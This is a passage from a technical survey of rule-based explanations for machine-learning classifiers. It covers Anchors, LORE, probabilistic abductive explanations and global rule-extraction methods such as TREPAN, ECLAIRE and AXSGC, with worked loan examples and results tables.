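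$$\text{prec}(A) = \Pr_{\mathbf{z} \sim D(\cdot \mid A)}\big[\kappa(\mathbf{z}) = \kappa(\mathbf{v})\big] \geq \tau.$$

Here $D$ is the perturbation distribution, which generates altered inputs, and $D(\cdot \mid A)$ generates only those that satisfy $A$. Ribeiro and colleagues set the target $\tau$ to 95%.

### How Anchors finds a rule

The perturbation distribution depends on the type of data. For a table, Anchors keeps the feature values in the rule and takes the rest of the row from a validation dataset. For text, it keeps the words in the rule and replaces the others with random words of the same part of speech, choosing words with similar meanings more often. In the review "This movie is not bad", the words "not" and "bad" together were an anchor for the prediction "positive". For an image, it keeps some patches and superimposes another picture on the rest.

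The search builds rules from the bottom up:

1. Start with the empty rule, which fits every input.
2. Extend each current rule by one more of the input's feature values, in every possible way.
3. Query the model on perturbed inputs to estimate the precision of these candidates, and keep the ten best. Keeping several candidates instead of one makes this a beam search, so one bad choice doesn't spoil the result.
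4. If any of them reliably meets the target, remember the one with the greatest coverage. From then on, ignore every rule with less coverage than that, since adding conditions can only reduce coverage.
5. Repeat until no candidates are left.

Step 3 uses most of the queries, because every estimate requires them. Ribeiro and colleagues treat the choice of where to sample as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who must find the best of several slot machines. Each candidate is a machine, and a query counts as a win if the model repeats its decision. To find the best candidate, the procedure samples from the current leader and from the rival whose precision could plausibly be highest. It stops comparing them once the rival's upper confidence bound is at most ten percentage points above the leader's lower bound. Weak candidates therefore get few queries. If it is still unclear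 whether the chosen rule meets the 95% target, the procedure keeps sampling that rule until this is clear.

Applicant A from the previous section has a stable income (4 points), low debt (3), a guarantor (2) and an account (1), and the bank lends to anyone with at least 5 points. The table gives the precision of the shortest rules in two populations. In one, all combinations are equally common. In the other, 60% of people have a stable income, 80% have low debt, 30% have a guarantor and 80% have an account, independently of each other.

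| Rule for granting the loan | Precision, all combinations equally common | Precision, uneven population |
|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 56.3% | 67.9% |
| Stable income | 87.5% | 97.2% |
| Low debt | 75.0% | 72.0% |
| Guarantor | 75.0% | 92.0% |
| Account | 62.5% | 69.6% |

In the even population, no single condition reaches 95% precision, so the search adds another. Four of the six pairs have a precision of 100%, and these are the applicant's four AXps. In the uneven population, "stable income" alone meets the 95% threshold and covers 60% of applicants. The search still tries "low debt and an account", which covers 64%, but rejects it because its precision is 72%.

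### Nearly always and always

The anchor "stable income" meets the 95% target but does not guarantee approval, because the bank refuses anyone who has a stable income and nothing else. In the uneven population, these people make up 2.8% of those with a stable income. More sampling would only confirm that the rule holds for the other 97.2%, so the rule would still meet the target.

An AXp has to hold for every input in the feature space, while an anchor has to hold only for nearly all inputs drawn from a particular distribution. An AXp therefore depends only on the model and the input being explained, but an anchor also depends on the distribution. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) recommends sample-based AXps as a rigorous alternative to Anchors, although these are guaranteed to hold only for the inputs in the sample.

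Anchors can also be long. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts that a man earns more than $50,000 a year, but with a probability of only 57%. Almost any change to his record would reverse the prediction, and the anchor needs nine of the 12 features.

### Can people use anchors?

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether anchors help people predict a model's behaviour. They compared anchors with LIME, their earlier method, which fits a linear model to the black box's outputs near an input and shows the features with the largest weights. The participants were 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course.

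The students studied a model that predicts income, a model that predicts re-arrest, and a system that answers questions about images. They predicted each model's output on new cases before and after seeing explanations, and could answer "I don't know" if they weren't very confident. The table shows the results after one explanation.

| Task | Correct answers: no explanation | Correct answers: LIME | Correct answers: anchor | Cases answered: LIME | Cases answered: anchor |
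|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 54.8% | 68.3% | 100.0% | 89.2% | 43.1% |
| Re-arrest | 83.1% | 98.1% | 97.8% | 55.4% | 24.6% |
| Image 1 | 61.5% | 57.5% | 93.0% | 71.5% | 31.9% |
| Image 2 | 68.4% | 76.3% | 98.9% | 54.2% | 27.3% |

The percentages of correct answers exclude cases where students said they didn't know. Anchors mainly helped students recognise when they couldn't predict the model. On the income task, students with a LIME explanation predicted roughly 61% of all cases correctly and 28% incorrectly, while students with an anchor predicted 43% correctly and none incorrectly. Students with an anchor took 13 seconds per prediction, compared with 29 seconds for those with a LIME explanation.

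After a second explanation, students were right more often with LIME than with anchors on the income task (89.9% against 87.4%), but much more often with anchors on the re-arrest task (95.8% against 72.9%). Twenty-one of the 26 students preferred anchors.

### LORE: reading a rule from a local tree

Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, instead train a small surrogate model around the input. Their method, LORE, generates neighbours of the input with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and recombines inputs and keeps the most suitable ones. Half of the search is for neighbours that get the same class as the input, and the other half is for neighbours that get the other class. LORE then trains a decision tree on these neighbours as the surrogate and reads the explanation from it.

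In one example, a 22-year-old with no job and no car asks for a loan of 10,000. The applicant's path through the tree gives the rule "deny the loan if the applicant is at most 25, has no job and asks for more than 5,000". LORE also looks for the paths to the other class that require the fewest changes. Here, those paths lead to approval for an applicant who is over 25 and asks for at most 5,000, or who has a job as a clerk and owns a car.

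LORE doesn't need a precision target, which Guidotti and colleagues consider an advantage over Anchors. But its rules are certain to hold only for the tree, so if the tree misrepresents the black box, the applicant could get the job and the car and still be refused.

### Checking the rules with a solver

When researchers can read the model, they can compare heuristic rules with the exact condition. In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) did this for boosted trees with 50 trees per class. For every distinct record in five datasets, they used a solver to look for an input that fits the explanation but gets another class. An explanation was incorrect if the solver found such an input. They checked the remaining explanations for redundant features.

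LIME doesn't produce rules, so the set of features it selected was treated as a rule. The number of features was set to the length of an abductive explanation (AXp) that had already been computed.

| Dataset | Anchors: incorrect | Anchors: correct but redundant | LIME: incorrect | LIME: correct but redundant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 80.5% | 1.6% | 61.3% | 7.9% |
| Lending | 3.0% | 0.0% | 24.0% | 0.4% |
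| Recidivism | 99.4% | 0.4% | 94.1% | 4.6% |
| COMPAS | 84.4% | 1.7% | 71.9% | 20.6% |
| German credit | 99.7% | 0.2% | 85.3% | 14.6% |

For example, Anchors gave an incorrect explanation for an animal classifier's prediction that a pit viper is a reptile. The rule was "no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins", but a toad in the same dataset also satisfies it, and the model classifies the toad as an amphibian.

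Ignatiev and colleagues repaired such rules by running the deletion algorithm and testing the anchor's own features last, to keep as many of them as possible. The repaired rule for the viper is "no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail". It keeps two of the anchor's four conditions and adds four others.

Some anchors became much longer when they were corrected to be exact. On the German credit data, anchors averaged 2.2 conditions before correction and 9.0 after. Even the shortest possible exact explanations averaged 6.3. On the lending data, where few anchors were wrong, the average rose only from 1.3 to 1.4. Checking a rule took a fraction of a second on four datasets and 1.3 seconds on German credit, so there is little reason to skip the check for models of this size.

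### Counting the exceptions

A rule with one exception and a rule that is wrong half the time both count as incorrect in that audit. Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, measured how often anchors fail. They trained binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations are all $-1$ or 1, because these translate efficiently into Boolean formulas. A model counter, a program that estimates how many inputs satisfy a formula, then gave the precision of each anchor:

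$$\frac{\text{number of inputs that fit the rule and get the stated class}}{\text{number of inputs that fit the rule}}$$

They checked 300 anchors on each of three datasets. Anchors itself reported an average precision of about 99%.

| Dataset | Average gap, all inputs | Average gap, nearby inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Lending | 13 points | 8 points |
| Recidivism | 25 points | 21 points |
| Adult (income) | 34 points | 20 points |

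"Nearby" inputs differ from the original on at most half of the features outside the rule. On the income data, the average precision over all inputs was therefore only about 65%.

The model counter gives every input equal weight, while Anchors samples from data, so these gaps don't prove that Anchors estimated its own precision badly. For the bank with the points system, "stable income" has a precision of 97.2% in one population and 87.5% in the other, and both figures are exact. The audit does show that the reported 99% doesn't hold across the whole feature space.

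Anchors do much better on real records. Ribeiro and colleagues tested them on held-out data from three datasets, with three types of model for each. Average precision ranged from 93.4% to 99.7%, and coverage from 1.1% to 28.6%.

Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues more recently found the same combination of high precision and frequent exceptions in the comparison of Anchors with CovAXp described earlier. They tested 322 anchors for random forests against rows from the training data. The average precision was 97%, but 256 anchors (about 80%) also matched at least one row from another class. These rows came from the datasets, so the exceptions can't be dismissed as combinations that never occur.

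### Probabilistic AXps

Formal researchers have also relaxed the guarantee, but in a way that keeps a precise definition. A set of features $X$ is a weak probabilistic AXp for input $\mathbf{v}$ and class $c$ if

$$\Pr_{\mathbf{x} \sim D}\Big[\kappa(\mathbf{x}) = c \ \Big|\ \bigwedge_{i \in X} (x_i = v_i)\Big] \geq \tau.$$

A set of features that meets the threshold $\tau$ is a probabilistic AXp if no proper subset also meets it. This is almost the same condition as for an anchor, but formal methods try to compute the probability from the model or prove a bound on the error, and they include minimality in the definition. If $\tau = 1$ and every input has nonzero probability, a probabilistic AXp is an ordinary AXp.

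Allowing exceptions shortens explanations because the prediction no longer has to hold for every setting of the remaining features. For example, the majority function with 21 features outputs 1 when at least 11 of them equal 1. For an input in which all the features equal 1, an AXp must fix 11 of them, since the other ten could all be 0. But if all inputs are equally likely, the free features are rarely almost all 0. Fixing seven features keeps the prediction at 1 with probability 97.1%, and fixing six does so with probability 94.1%.

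The price, as mentioned earlier, is that adding a feature can lower the probability, so one pass of the deletion algorithm may not be enough. Under the three-feature lending rule, $(x_1 \wedge x_2) \vee x_3$, applicant $(1,1,0)$ gets a loan because of a stable income and low debt. If all inputs are equally likely, the probabilities are:

| Features fixed | Probability of a loan |
|---|---|
| None | 62.5% |
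| Income | 75% |
| Debt | 75% |
| Guarantor (absent) | 25% |
| Income and guarantor | 50% |
| Debt and guarantor | 50% |
| Income and debt | 100% |
| All three | 100% |

Fixing the missing guarantor lowers the probability because it rules out one way to get a loan. Suppose the threshold is 70% and the deletion algorithm tests income, debt and guarantor in that order. It keeps income because fixing only debt and guarantor gives 50%, and it keeps debt because fixing only income and guarantor also gives 50%. It then drops guarantor and returns income and debt, even though fixing income alone gives 75%, which is enough.

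Further passes don't always solve this. Consider a classifier that returns 1 unless exactly two of its three features equal 1, and take the input $(1,1,1)$ with a threshold of 60%. Removing any one feature lowers the probability of returning 1 from 100% to 50%, so the algorithm keeps all three. Yet the empty set meets the threshold, because the classifier returns 1 for five of the eight inputs (62.5%). Confirming that a probabilistic explanation is minimal may therefore require checking all its subsets instead of removing features one at a time.

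Finding a short explanation is harder still. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that it is $\text{NP}^{\text{PP}}$-complete to decide whether a Boolean circuit has a probabilistic explanation with at most $k$ features and a given error, according to Koriche, Lagniez and colleagues (2024) in *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming*. PP covers questions such as whether a formula is true for more than half of its inputs. Here, NP corresponds to choosing the features and PP to the counting needed to test each choice. A probabilistic explanation can allow exceptions, so one counterexample doesn't rule out a set of features as it would for an ordinary AXp.

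### Practical algorithms

One compromise is to give up full minimality. In *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2024) look for feature sets that meet the threshold but fall below it if any single feature is removed. In the example with exactly two features equal to 1, the set of all three features would qualify, even though the empty set also meets the threshold.

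Koriche and colleagues instead cap the rule's length and minimise its error. Their method queries the black box on random inputs and passes the results to a constraint solver. The solver searches for a rule that uses at most $k$ of the explained input's feature values and makes the fewest mistakes on this sample. A mistake is either an input of another class that fits the rule or an input of the same class that doesn't.

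With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error is within $\varepsilon$ of the best that any such rule could achieve if the number of queries is at least

$$m = \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\Big[k \ln d + \ln\frac{2}{\delta}\Big],$$

where $d$ is the number of yes/no features. For five conditions, 60 features, a margin of 10 percentage points and 95% confidence, that is about 4,800 queries. However, the resulting bound on an explanation's error holds only on average over the inputs to be explained.

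The researchers explained neural networks on 25 datasets, using 1,000 queries per explanation and at most five conditions. The average error was below 20% on 20 datasets, below 10% on nine, and 5% or less on only three. It exceeded 50% on two. So even a solver often couldn't find a rule of at most five conditions that met the usual 95% target.

Anchors had a higher error on every dataset, between 28% and 97%, but the test favoured the new method. Anchors sometimes returned a rule for a class other than the one the model had assigned. The test inputs also set every yes/no feature at random, but the researchers had split each numeric attribute into three such features, one for each range of values, so only one of the three can be true. For the iris data, with four measurements per flower, only about 2% of these inputs describe a possible flower. Anchors is designed for realistic inputs, so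 its errors on the others are weak evidence of how it would perform in use.

### When are exceptions acceptable?

The strongest practical reason to accept exceptions is that they allow shorter rules. A customer can remember the two conditions of a typical anchor for a German credit decision, but probably not nine. Koriche and colleagues limit their explanations to seven features, citing the psychologist George Miller's estimate that people can handle about seven items at once. If someone only wants a general idea of how a model behaves, a short rule with a few exceptions may teach them more than a long one that is always right.

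Impossible inputs can make an AXp longer than necessary, but they don't affect a probabilistic rule if the distribution gives them zero probability. Anchors only partly excludes them. For example, it can keep "husband" fixed and take the other values from a woman's record, which produces an input that is both "husband" and "female". Constraints on which inputs are possible can remove such cases without allowing the rule to have exceptions among real people.

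The small errors of single rules can add up when the rules are joined into a DNF. Suppose ten rules for granting a loan each fit 95 people the bank approves and five it refuses. If the approved people are the same for every rule but the refused people are all different, the DNF fits 95 approved people and 50 refused ones. Its precision is only 66%, although every rule meets the 95% target. Joining AXps doesn't cause this problem, because they have no exceptions.

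It also matters who the exceptions are. If a bank approves every applicant with stable income and low debt except those from a minority making up 4% of that group, the rule "stable income and low debt" has a precision of 96%. Anchors would accept this rule, even though it leaves out minority membership. An AXp for an approved applicant would have to include membership of the majority, or some other fact that rules out such a refusal.

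## How do global rule-extraction methods work, and how closely do they match?

Global rule-extraction methods fit one set of rules to a whole classifier, instead of combining rules that each describe its behaviour near one input. They can handle models that are too large for an exact solver, but their rules usually disagree with the model on some inputs. Most of this research is on neural networks and goes back to the late 1980s.

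In 1995, Robert Andrews, Joachim Diederich and Alan Tickle divided the methods into three groups, and researchers still use their terms. Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, summarise the division:

- Decompositional methods look inside the network, at its weights or at the outputs of its hidden units.
- Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and learn rules that imitate its answers.
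- Eclectic methods mix the two approaches.

A journalist who can only query a bank's website has to use a pedagogical method. The bank can use any of them.

### Reading rules from the weights: M-of-N

An M-of-N rule is true if at least M of its N conditions hold. *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) describes a way to read such rules from a network's weights. Towell and Shavlik took approximate rules from biology textbooks and papers and used a program called KBANN to turn them into a network. They then trained the network on examples to correct it and used the M-of-N method to translate it back into rules.

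The method assumes that every hidden unit is either almost fully on or almost fully off. A unit then works like the bank with the points system: it adds up the weights of its active inputs and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. One could list every combination of inputs that exceeds the threshold, but the list soon becomes long. SUBSET, a program that does this with a cap on the number of rules, produced 322 rules for one of the biological tasks. Towell and Shavlik noticed that many such rules were variations on a single "at least M of N" pattern, and designed their method to look for this pattern directly:

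1. Group the weights entering each unit that have similar values.
2. Replace every weight in a group with the group's average.
3. Drop the groups that can't affect whether the unit switches on, and those that never mattered for a training example.
4. Retrain the thresholds while keeping the weights fixed, to repair some of the damage.
5. Write each unit as a rule that compares a weighted sum with its threshold.
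6. Rewrite the rules without weights where this is possible.

In one of their examples, a unit has three inputs with a weight of about 6.1 and four with a weight of about 1.1. If its threshold is 11, one heavy input and all four light ones fall short at about 10.5, while two heavy inputs are enough at about 12.2. The light inputs therefore never change the result, and the rule is "at least two of the three heavy inputs".

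Step 5 describes the altered network exactly, so the disagreement with the original network comes from the first four steps and from the assumption that units are fully on or off. Step 6 costs no agreement, but it can make the rules longer. Another of their examples is a unit that switches on when

$$5.1 \times (\text{number true among } B, C, D, E) + 3.5 \times (\text{number true among } X, Y, Z) > 10.$$

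This is equivalent to three rules: two from the first group, one from the first group and two from the second, or all three from the second. A DNF must list each combination as a separate term, so it needs 6, 12 and 1 terms for these rules, 19 in total. The method keeps the weights if removing them would take more than five rules.

Towell and Shavlik tested the method on recognising promoters (short stretches of DNA where a cell starts to read a gene) and finding splice junctions (the borders of the stretches that a cell cuts out before it makes a protein). On the training examples, the M-of-N rules agreed with the network 99% of the time for promoters and 93% for splice junctions. SUBSET's rules agreed 87% and 86% of the time, although there were more than 300 of them for each task. The M-of-N rule sets were smaller than the textbook sets they started from, which had 14 and 21 rules.

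These percentages come from a tiny part of the feature space. The promoter data contain 106 sequences of 57 DNA letters, out of $4^{57}$ (about $2 \times 10^{34}$) possible sequences. The M-of-N rules also gave the same wrong answer as the network on only 10% of the promoter training examples it misclassified, and on 31% of the splice-junction ones.

Researchers disagree about which of the three groups M-of-N belongs to. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) classifies early extraction from KBANN networks as decompositional because the extraction uses the network's weights. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues classify M-of-N as eclectic. They say eclectic methods either assume a single hidden layer or need control over how the network is trained.

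### Imitating the answers: TREPAN

Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* introduced TREPAN, the classic pedagogical method, in the mid-1990s. TREPAN learns a decision tree from a network's answers and needs nothing else from the network, so the same program could explain any other classifier that accepts queries.

An ordinary tree-learning program runs short of data as the tree grows, because fewer training examples reach each new branch. TREPAN can make up more examples and ask the network to classify them. To study applicants with a stable income and no guarantor, for instance, it fixes those two values and draws the others at random, following their frequencies in the training data. It works as follows:

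1. Replace the label of every training example with the network's answer.
2. Choose the leaf where a new test could improve fidelity the most.
3. Generate enough extra inputs for that leaf to have at least 1,000 examples, and find the single test that best separates the classes.
4. Try to improve this test by turning it into an M-of-N condition, one added feature at a time.
5. Leave a branch alone if further queries show that almost all its inputs get the same class.
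6. Stop when no leaves need splitting or the tree reaches its size limit.

In step 2, TREPAN multiplies the share of inputs that reach a leaf by the share of those inputs on which tree and network disagree. A leaf that 40% of inputs reach, with 10% disagreement, scores 0.04. A leaf that 10% reach, with 50% disagreement, scores 0.05, so TREPAN splits it first.

Craven and Shavlik limited the trees to 15 internal nodes (nodes with a test). The table shows their results on test data, where "correct" means agreement with the labels and "fidelity" means agreement with the network. C4.5 is a standard program that learns a tree from the labels without using a network.

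| Task | Fidelity of TREPAN tree | Network correct | TREPAN tree correct | C4.5 tree correct | Internal nodes in TREPAN tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 85.7% | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 92.4% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 10.0 |
| Congressional votes | 95.9% | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 11.2 |

On the promoter data, the tree agreed with the labels 87.6% of the time, but it agreed less often with the network it was meant to describe. Someone who saw only that figure might overestimate how well the tree describes the network.

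The trees are also more complex than their node counts suggest, because one M-of-N test can mention several features. The protein-coding tree had ten tests but mentioned 36 feature values. Craven and Shavlik acknowledge that some networks may need very large trees for high fidelity, and in those cases the size limit favours readability over fidelity.

### Working through the layers: DeepRED and ECLAIRE

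M-of-N was designed for networks that start out as readable rules. DeepRED, a decompositional method from 2016, works on ordinary networks with many layers. It first learns a decision tree that predicts the network's class from the outputs of the last hidden layer. This tree's rules contain conditions such as "unit 3 is above 0.2". DeepRED then uses the outputs of the previous layer to learn when each condition holds, and repeats this until every condition concerns an input feature.

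The running time of DeepRED, and of an improved version called REM-D, can grow exponentially when they combine these rules. Suppose a rule has three conditions, and each can be met in four ways in the previous layer. Substituting those for the conditions turns the rule into $4 \times 4 \times 4 = 64$ rules, whose conditions must then be replaced in the same way using the layer before that.

ECLAIRE, the method of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, avoids this by replacing a rule's conditions all at once:

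1. Record the network's class for every training input.
2. For each hidden layer, learn a tree that predicts this class from the layer's outputs, and turn its paths into rules.
3. For each rule, note which training inputs satisfy all its conditions, and learn a second tree that predicts this from the input features.
4. Turn each path of the second tree that predicts "satisfied" into a final rule, with the class of the rule it replaces.

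If two rules about a hidden layer can each arise in four ways, they produce eight final rules. With the tree-learning program C5.0, ECLAIRE's running time grows at most in proportion to $dN^3m$ for $d$ hidden layers, $N$ training inputs and at most $m$ units in a layer. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found ECLAIRE's rules more accurate and easier to read than those of DeepRED and REM-D.

ECLAIRE loses some precision in exchange for speed, because both trees are approximations learned from a finite sample. The final rules can also contradict each other. ECLAIRE settles conflicts by majority vote and gives a default class to inputs that match no rule. Therefore, unlike a term in an exact DNF, a single rule is not always a sufficient reason for a decision.

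### Keeping the layers in the explanation

*xDNN(ASP)* (Trieu and Son, 2026) avoids the explosion differently, by leaving the hidden units in the explanation. It also learns trees from layer to layer, but it doesn't rewrite everything in terms of the input features. The result is a logic program in which some rules define conditions that other rules use.

Their smallest example is a network for "exclusive or", which should return 1 if exactly one of its two yes/no inputs is 1. The extracted program amounts to this:

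- The class is 0 if a certain unit in the second hidden layer is at most −0.372, and 1 otherwise.
- That unit is at most −0.372 if a certain unit in the first hidden layer is either at most 0.223 or above 0.746.
- The unit in the first layer is at most 0.223 if both inputs are 0, and above 0.746 if both are 1.

Substituting the conditions gives a DNF for class 0, $(\neg x_1 \wedge \neg x_2) \vee (x_1 \wedge x_2)$. It matches the network exactly on yes/no inputs, which is easy to confirm because the training data contain all four possible inputs.

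In a harder test, each input had ten numbers between 0 and 1, and the label was the "exclusive or" of the first two after rounding. The most accurate network was correct on 96.3% of test inputs, and the program extracted from it on 94.0%. When the label also depended on a third number, the most accurate program was correct on 83.4% of test inputs, and the network it came from on 91.9%. A decision tree learned directly from the data was correct on 84.4% for the first task and 52.3% for the second, little better than chance. A learner that picks one feature at a time struggles with such labels, as does the greedy search for precision described earlier. The hidden layers of a trained network have already combined the features, which is a good reason to use those layers for extraction when they are accessible.

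ECLAIRE's results varied more. For one network design on the first task, its rules were 99.5% accurate in one round of testing and about 65% accurate in another.

The size of an xDNN(ASP) program grows only in proportion to the size of the network, but Trieu and Son concede that the program may still be hard to read. For example, someone who wants to know why a bank refused a loan has to follow a chain of conditions on hidden units that have no everyday meaning.

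### Balancing fidelity, size and overlap

Most of the methods above prioritise agreement and control the size of the rules by setting a limit or simplifying afterwards. BETA, the method in *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (2017), uses a single search to find if-then rules, balancing agreement with the black box against the rules' number, length and overlap.

BETA arranges its rules in two levels. The outer conditions describe groups of inputs, and the inner rules describe the decisions within each group. For the three-feature lending rule, a two-level set could be:

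- If the applicant has a guarantor: grant.
- If the applicant has no guarantor:
  - if income is stable and debt is low, grant
  - if income is stable and debt is high, refuse
  - if income is unstable, refuse.

Every applicant matches exactly one of these rules, so no two rules can conflict. But to avoid overlap, the rule for a stable income and low debt must also include the lack of a guarantor, as it would in a decision tree, even though that isn't part of the reason for the loan. A search that penalises overlap can therefore favour rules that aren't prime implicants.

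MUSE, a follow-up method from 2019, lets the user choose which features appear in the outer conditions. An auditor who suspects discrimination could ask for separate rules for men and women and compare them.

Any single score combining fidelity and size depends on how each is weighted. In *Synthesizing Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Models*, Torfah, Shah and colleagues (2021) instead look for all the best compromises, meaning explanations that can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. In their example, an automated taxiing system sometimes has to hand over to a safer controller. They use small decision diagrams to describe when the system can be trusted, and score the diagrams for simplicity and agreement with a sample.

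| Diagram | Agreement with sample | Simplicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Most detailed | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Middle | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Simplest | 0.61 | 0.95 |

The second diagram is much simpler than the first and loses four percentage points of agreement. The third is only slightly simpler than the second and loses another 29 points. Most readers would probably choose the second, but a method that returns a single answer wouldn't show them the alternatives.

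### What simplification costs

Merging two terms that differ in one value, or deleting a term that others already cover, simplifies the rules without changing their function, so agreement with the model stays the same. Pruning branches, dropping rare terms, ignoring features and limiting depth can all change the function.

A limit on depth can prevent a tree from matching the lending rule exactly. If all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, a tree with no tests grants every application and has a fidelity of 62.5%. One test, for a guarantor, raises this to 87.5%. Allowing a second test on each path doesn't help, because at least one kind of applicant still gets the wrong answer. Allowing a third makes an exact match possible, but someone who stopped at two because the second test brought no improvement would never find it.

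Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, in *Entropy-Based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*, use both kinds of simplification to get one DNF per class. Their networks read concepts that people understand, such as "has a red wing", and training penalises a network for spreading its attention over many of them. Their method then extracts a formula in these steps:

1. Drop the concepts to which the network gives little weight.
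2. Round the remaining values to 0 or 1.
3. List the combinations that occur in the data, with the network's class for each.
4. Write each combination in the class as a term, and add terms to the formula, most common first, as long as this improves its accuracy on separate data.
5. Simplify the formula with the Quine–McCluskey method.

The last step doesn't change any answer, but any of the others can make the formula disagree with the network. For example, rounding turns both (0.1, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.9) into (0, 1), so the formula must give them the same output even if the network doesn't. Combinations missing from the data can also cause errors.

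On test data, fidelity was 79.1% for predicting whether intensive-care patients recover, 90.9% for telling electoral democracies from other regimes, 99.6% for telling odd digits from even ones and 99.9% for identifying bird species. Barbiero and colleagues trained the networks to be explainable, so these figures don't show how well the method would describe an existing black box.

### From AXps to rules for a whole network: AXSGC

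*From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) combines exact local explanations with approximate global ones. Its method, AXSGC, explains networks that classify the nodes of a graph. In the Cora dataset, for example, each node is a scientific paper, each link is a citation, and the network predicts a paper's topic from its words and those of papers up to two links away.

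The networks use simple graph convolution (SGC), whose scores are linear, so the budget test for linear models also works here. AXSGC starts with every word that occurs in the paper or its neighbourhood and drops words one at a time, as long as the predicted topic would stay the same in the worst case. The worst case only includes removing words, not adding them, so the guarantee is narrower than that of an ordinary AXp.

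These explanations are long. On Cora, half contain 32 or more word occurrences, and the longest contains 2,426. To find a general pattern, AXSGC discards which neighbour each word came from and keeps only the distance. A typical condition is "the word 'genetic' is in this paper's AXp through a paper one link away". A decision tree of depth at most 12 then learns to predict the network's answer from such conditions. Joining the tree's paths that lead to the same class gives one DNF per class.

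Cavalcante and Rocha compared AXSGC with LogicXGNN, another 2026 method, using the same depth limit for both. LogicXGNN describes each node by the shape of its neighbourhood and by thresholds on the network's internal values, and also combines these conditions with a decision tree.

| Dataset | AXSGC: fidelity | AXSGC: rules | AXSGC: conditions per rule | LogicXGNN: fidelity | LogicXGNN: rules | LogicXGNN: conditions per rule |
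|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAShapes (artificial) | 100% | 6 | 2.5 | 100% | 4 | 1.8 |
| Cora | 90.7% | 77 | 8.1 | 78.6% | 318 | 9.4 |
| Citeseer | 83.5% | 72 | 9.5 | 76.6% | 445 | 9.6 |
| PubMed | 99.9% | 31 | 4.2 | 69.7% | 153 | 7.6 |

On the three real datasets, AXSGC had higher fidelity with far fewer rules, so more rules don't always mean a closer match when the methods use different building blocks. But 77 rules with about eight conditions each contain about 620 conditions in total, which few people would read. The ten most widely applicable rules cover about 80% of the papers in Cora.

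Both methods reached 100% only on BAShapes, an artificial graph of 700 nodes. Its creators attached small house-shaped groups of nodes to a random network, and a node's class depends on its place in this structure. The only features are the nodes' link counts, and the SGC network classified every test node correctly, so a few conditions are enough to separate the classes. The 100% was measured on the test nodes of this one graph and doesn't prove that the rules would match the network on other graphs, whereas exact equivalents such as born-again trees come with that kind of proof.

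The PubMed result looks almost as good, but the network's reported accuracy on the labels is also 99.9%. Networks of this kind usually get around 80% on PubMed, so something about this experiment may be unusual.

A more basic limitation is that AXSGC's rules can summarise the network's decisions but can't predict its output for a new paper. The rules' conditions refer to the paper's own AXp, and computing that AXp requires first running the network to find out which topic it predicts.

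This also makes high fidelity easier to achieve, because an AXp reveals information about the decision it explains. With only two topics, a word that counts against the predicted topic never stays in the AXp, since the worst case already assumes that the word is present and fixing it changes nothing. Every word in the AXp therefore favours the predicted topic, so a single word is enough to identify it. With more topics, a word in the AXp only rules out the topic that it supports least. This may partly explain why fidelity was highest on PubMed, which has three topics, while Cora has seven and Citeseer six. LogicXGNN's conditions don't depend on an explanation of the final answer, so the comparison isn't entirely fair.

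### Matching the labels instead of the model

Many papers on rule extraction report how often the rules agree with the labels in the data. This is useful to someone who wants to replace the model with the rules, but it can mislead someone who wants to understand the model. In Trieu and Son's first test, the true formula for the labels has two terms, one for when the first number rounds to 1 and the second to 0, and one for the reverse. This formula is 100% accurate, but it agrees with the best network on only 96.3% of the test inputs (its fidelity), because the network gets the other 3.7% wrong.

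Trieu and Son use "fidelity" to mean a comparison of the rules' accuracy with the network's. As with the short credit formula and the neural network earlier, this doesn't show how often the two agree. On Trieu and Son's harder task, the network was wrong on 8.1% of inputs and the rules on 16.6%. The two would agree on 91.5% of inputs if the rules made all the network's mistakes too, but on only 75.3% if they had no mistakes in common.

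*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) evolves a population of rule sets to match a neural network. In each generation, it combines and mutates the rule sets and keeps those that agree best with the network. A second version also rewards rule sets for having few conditions.

The researchers tested this on three medical datasets. They trained each network on patients with ordinary values, for example the middle 80%, and kept the patients with extreme values for a separate test. The table shows averages over ten runs with the 80% split, and its rule accuracies are for the version that rewards short rule sets.

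| Dataset | Conditions: agreement only | Conditions: agreement and size | Ordinary patients: network correct | Ordinary patients: rules correct | Extreme patients: network correct | Extreme patients: rules correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 38.6 | 1.5 | 100.0% | 94.7% | 75.9% | 92.5% |
| Heart disease | 132.4 | 7.0 | 88.8% | 89.3% | 77.7% | 84.8% |
| Diabetes | 102.9 | 5.8 | 74.9% | 72.4% | 69.2% | 69.8% |

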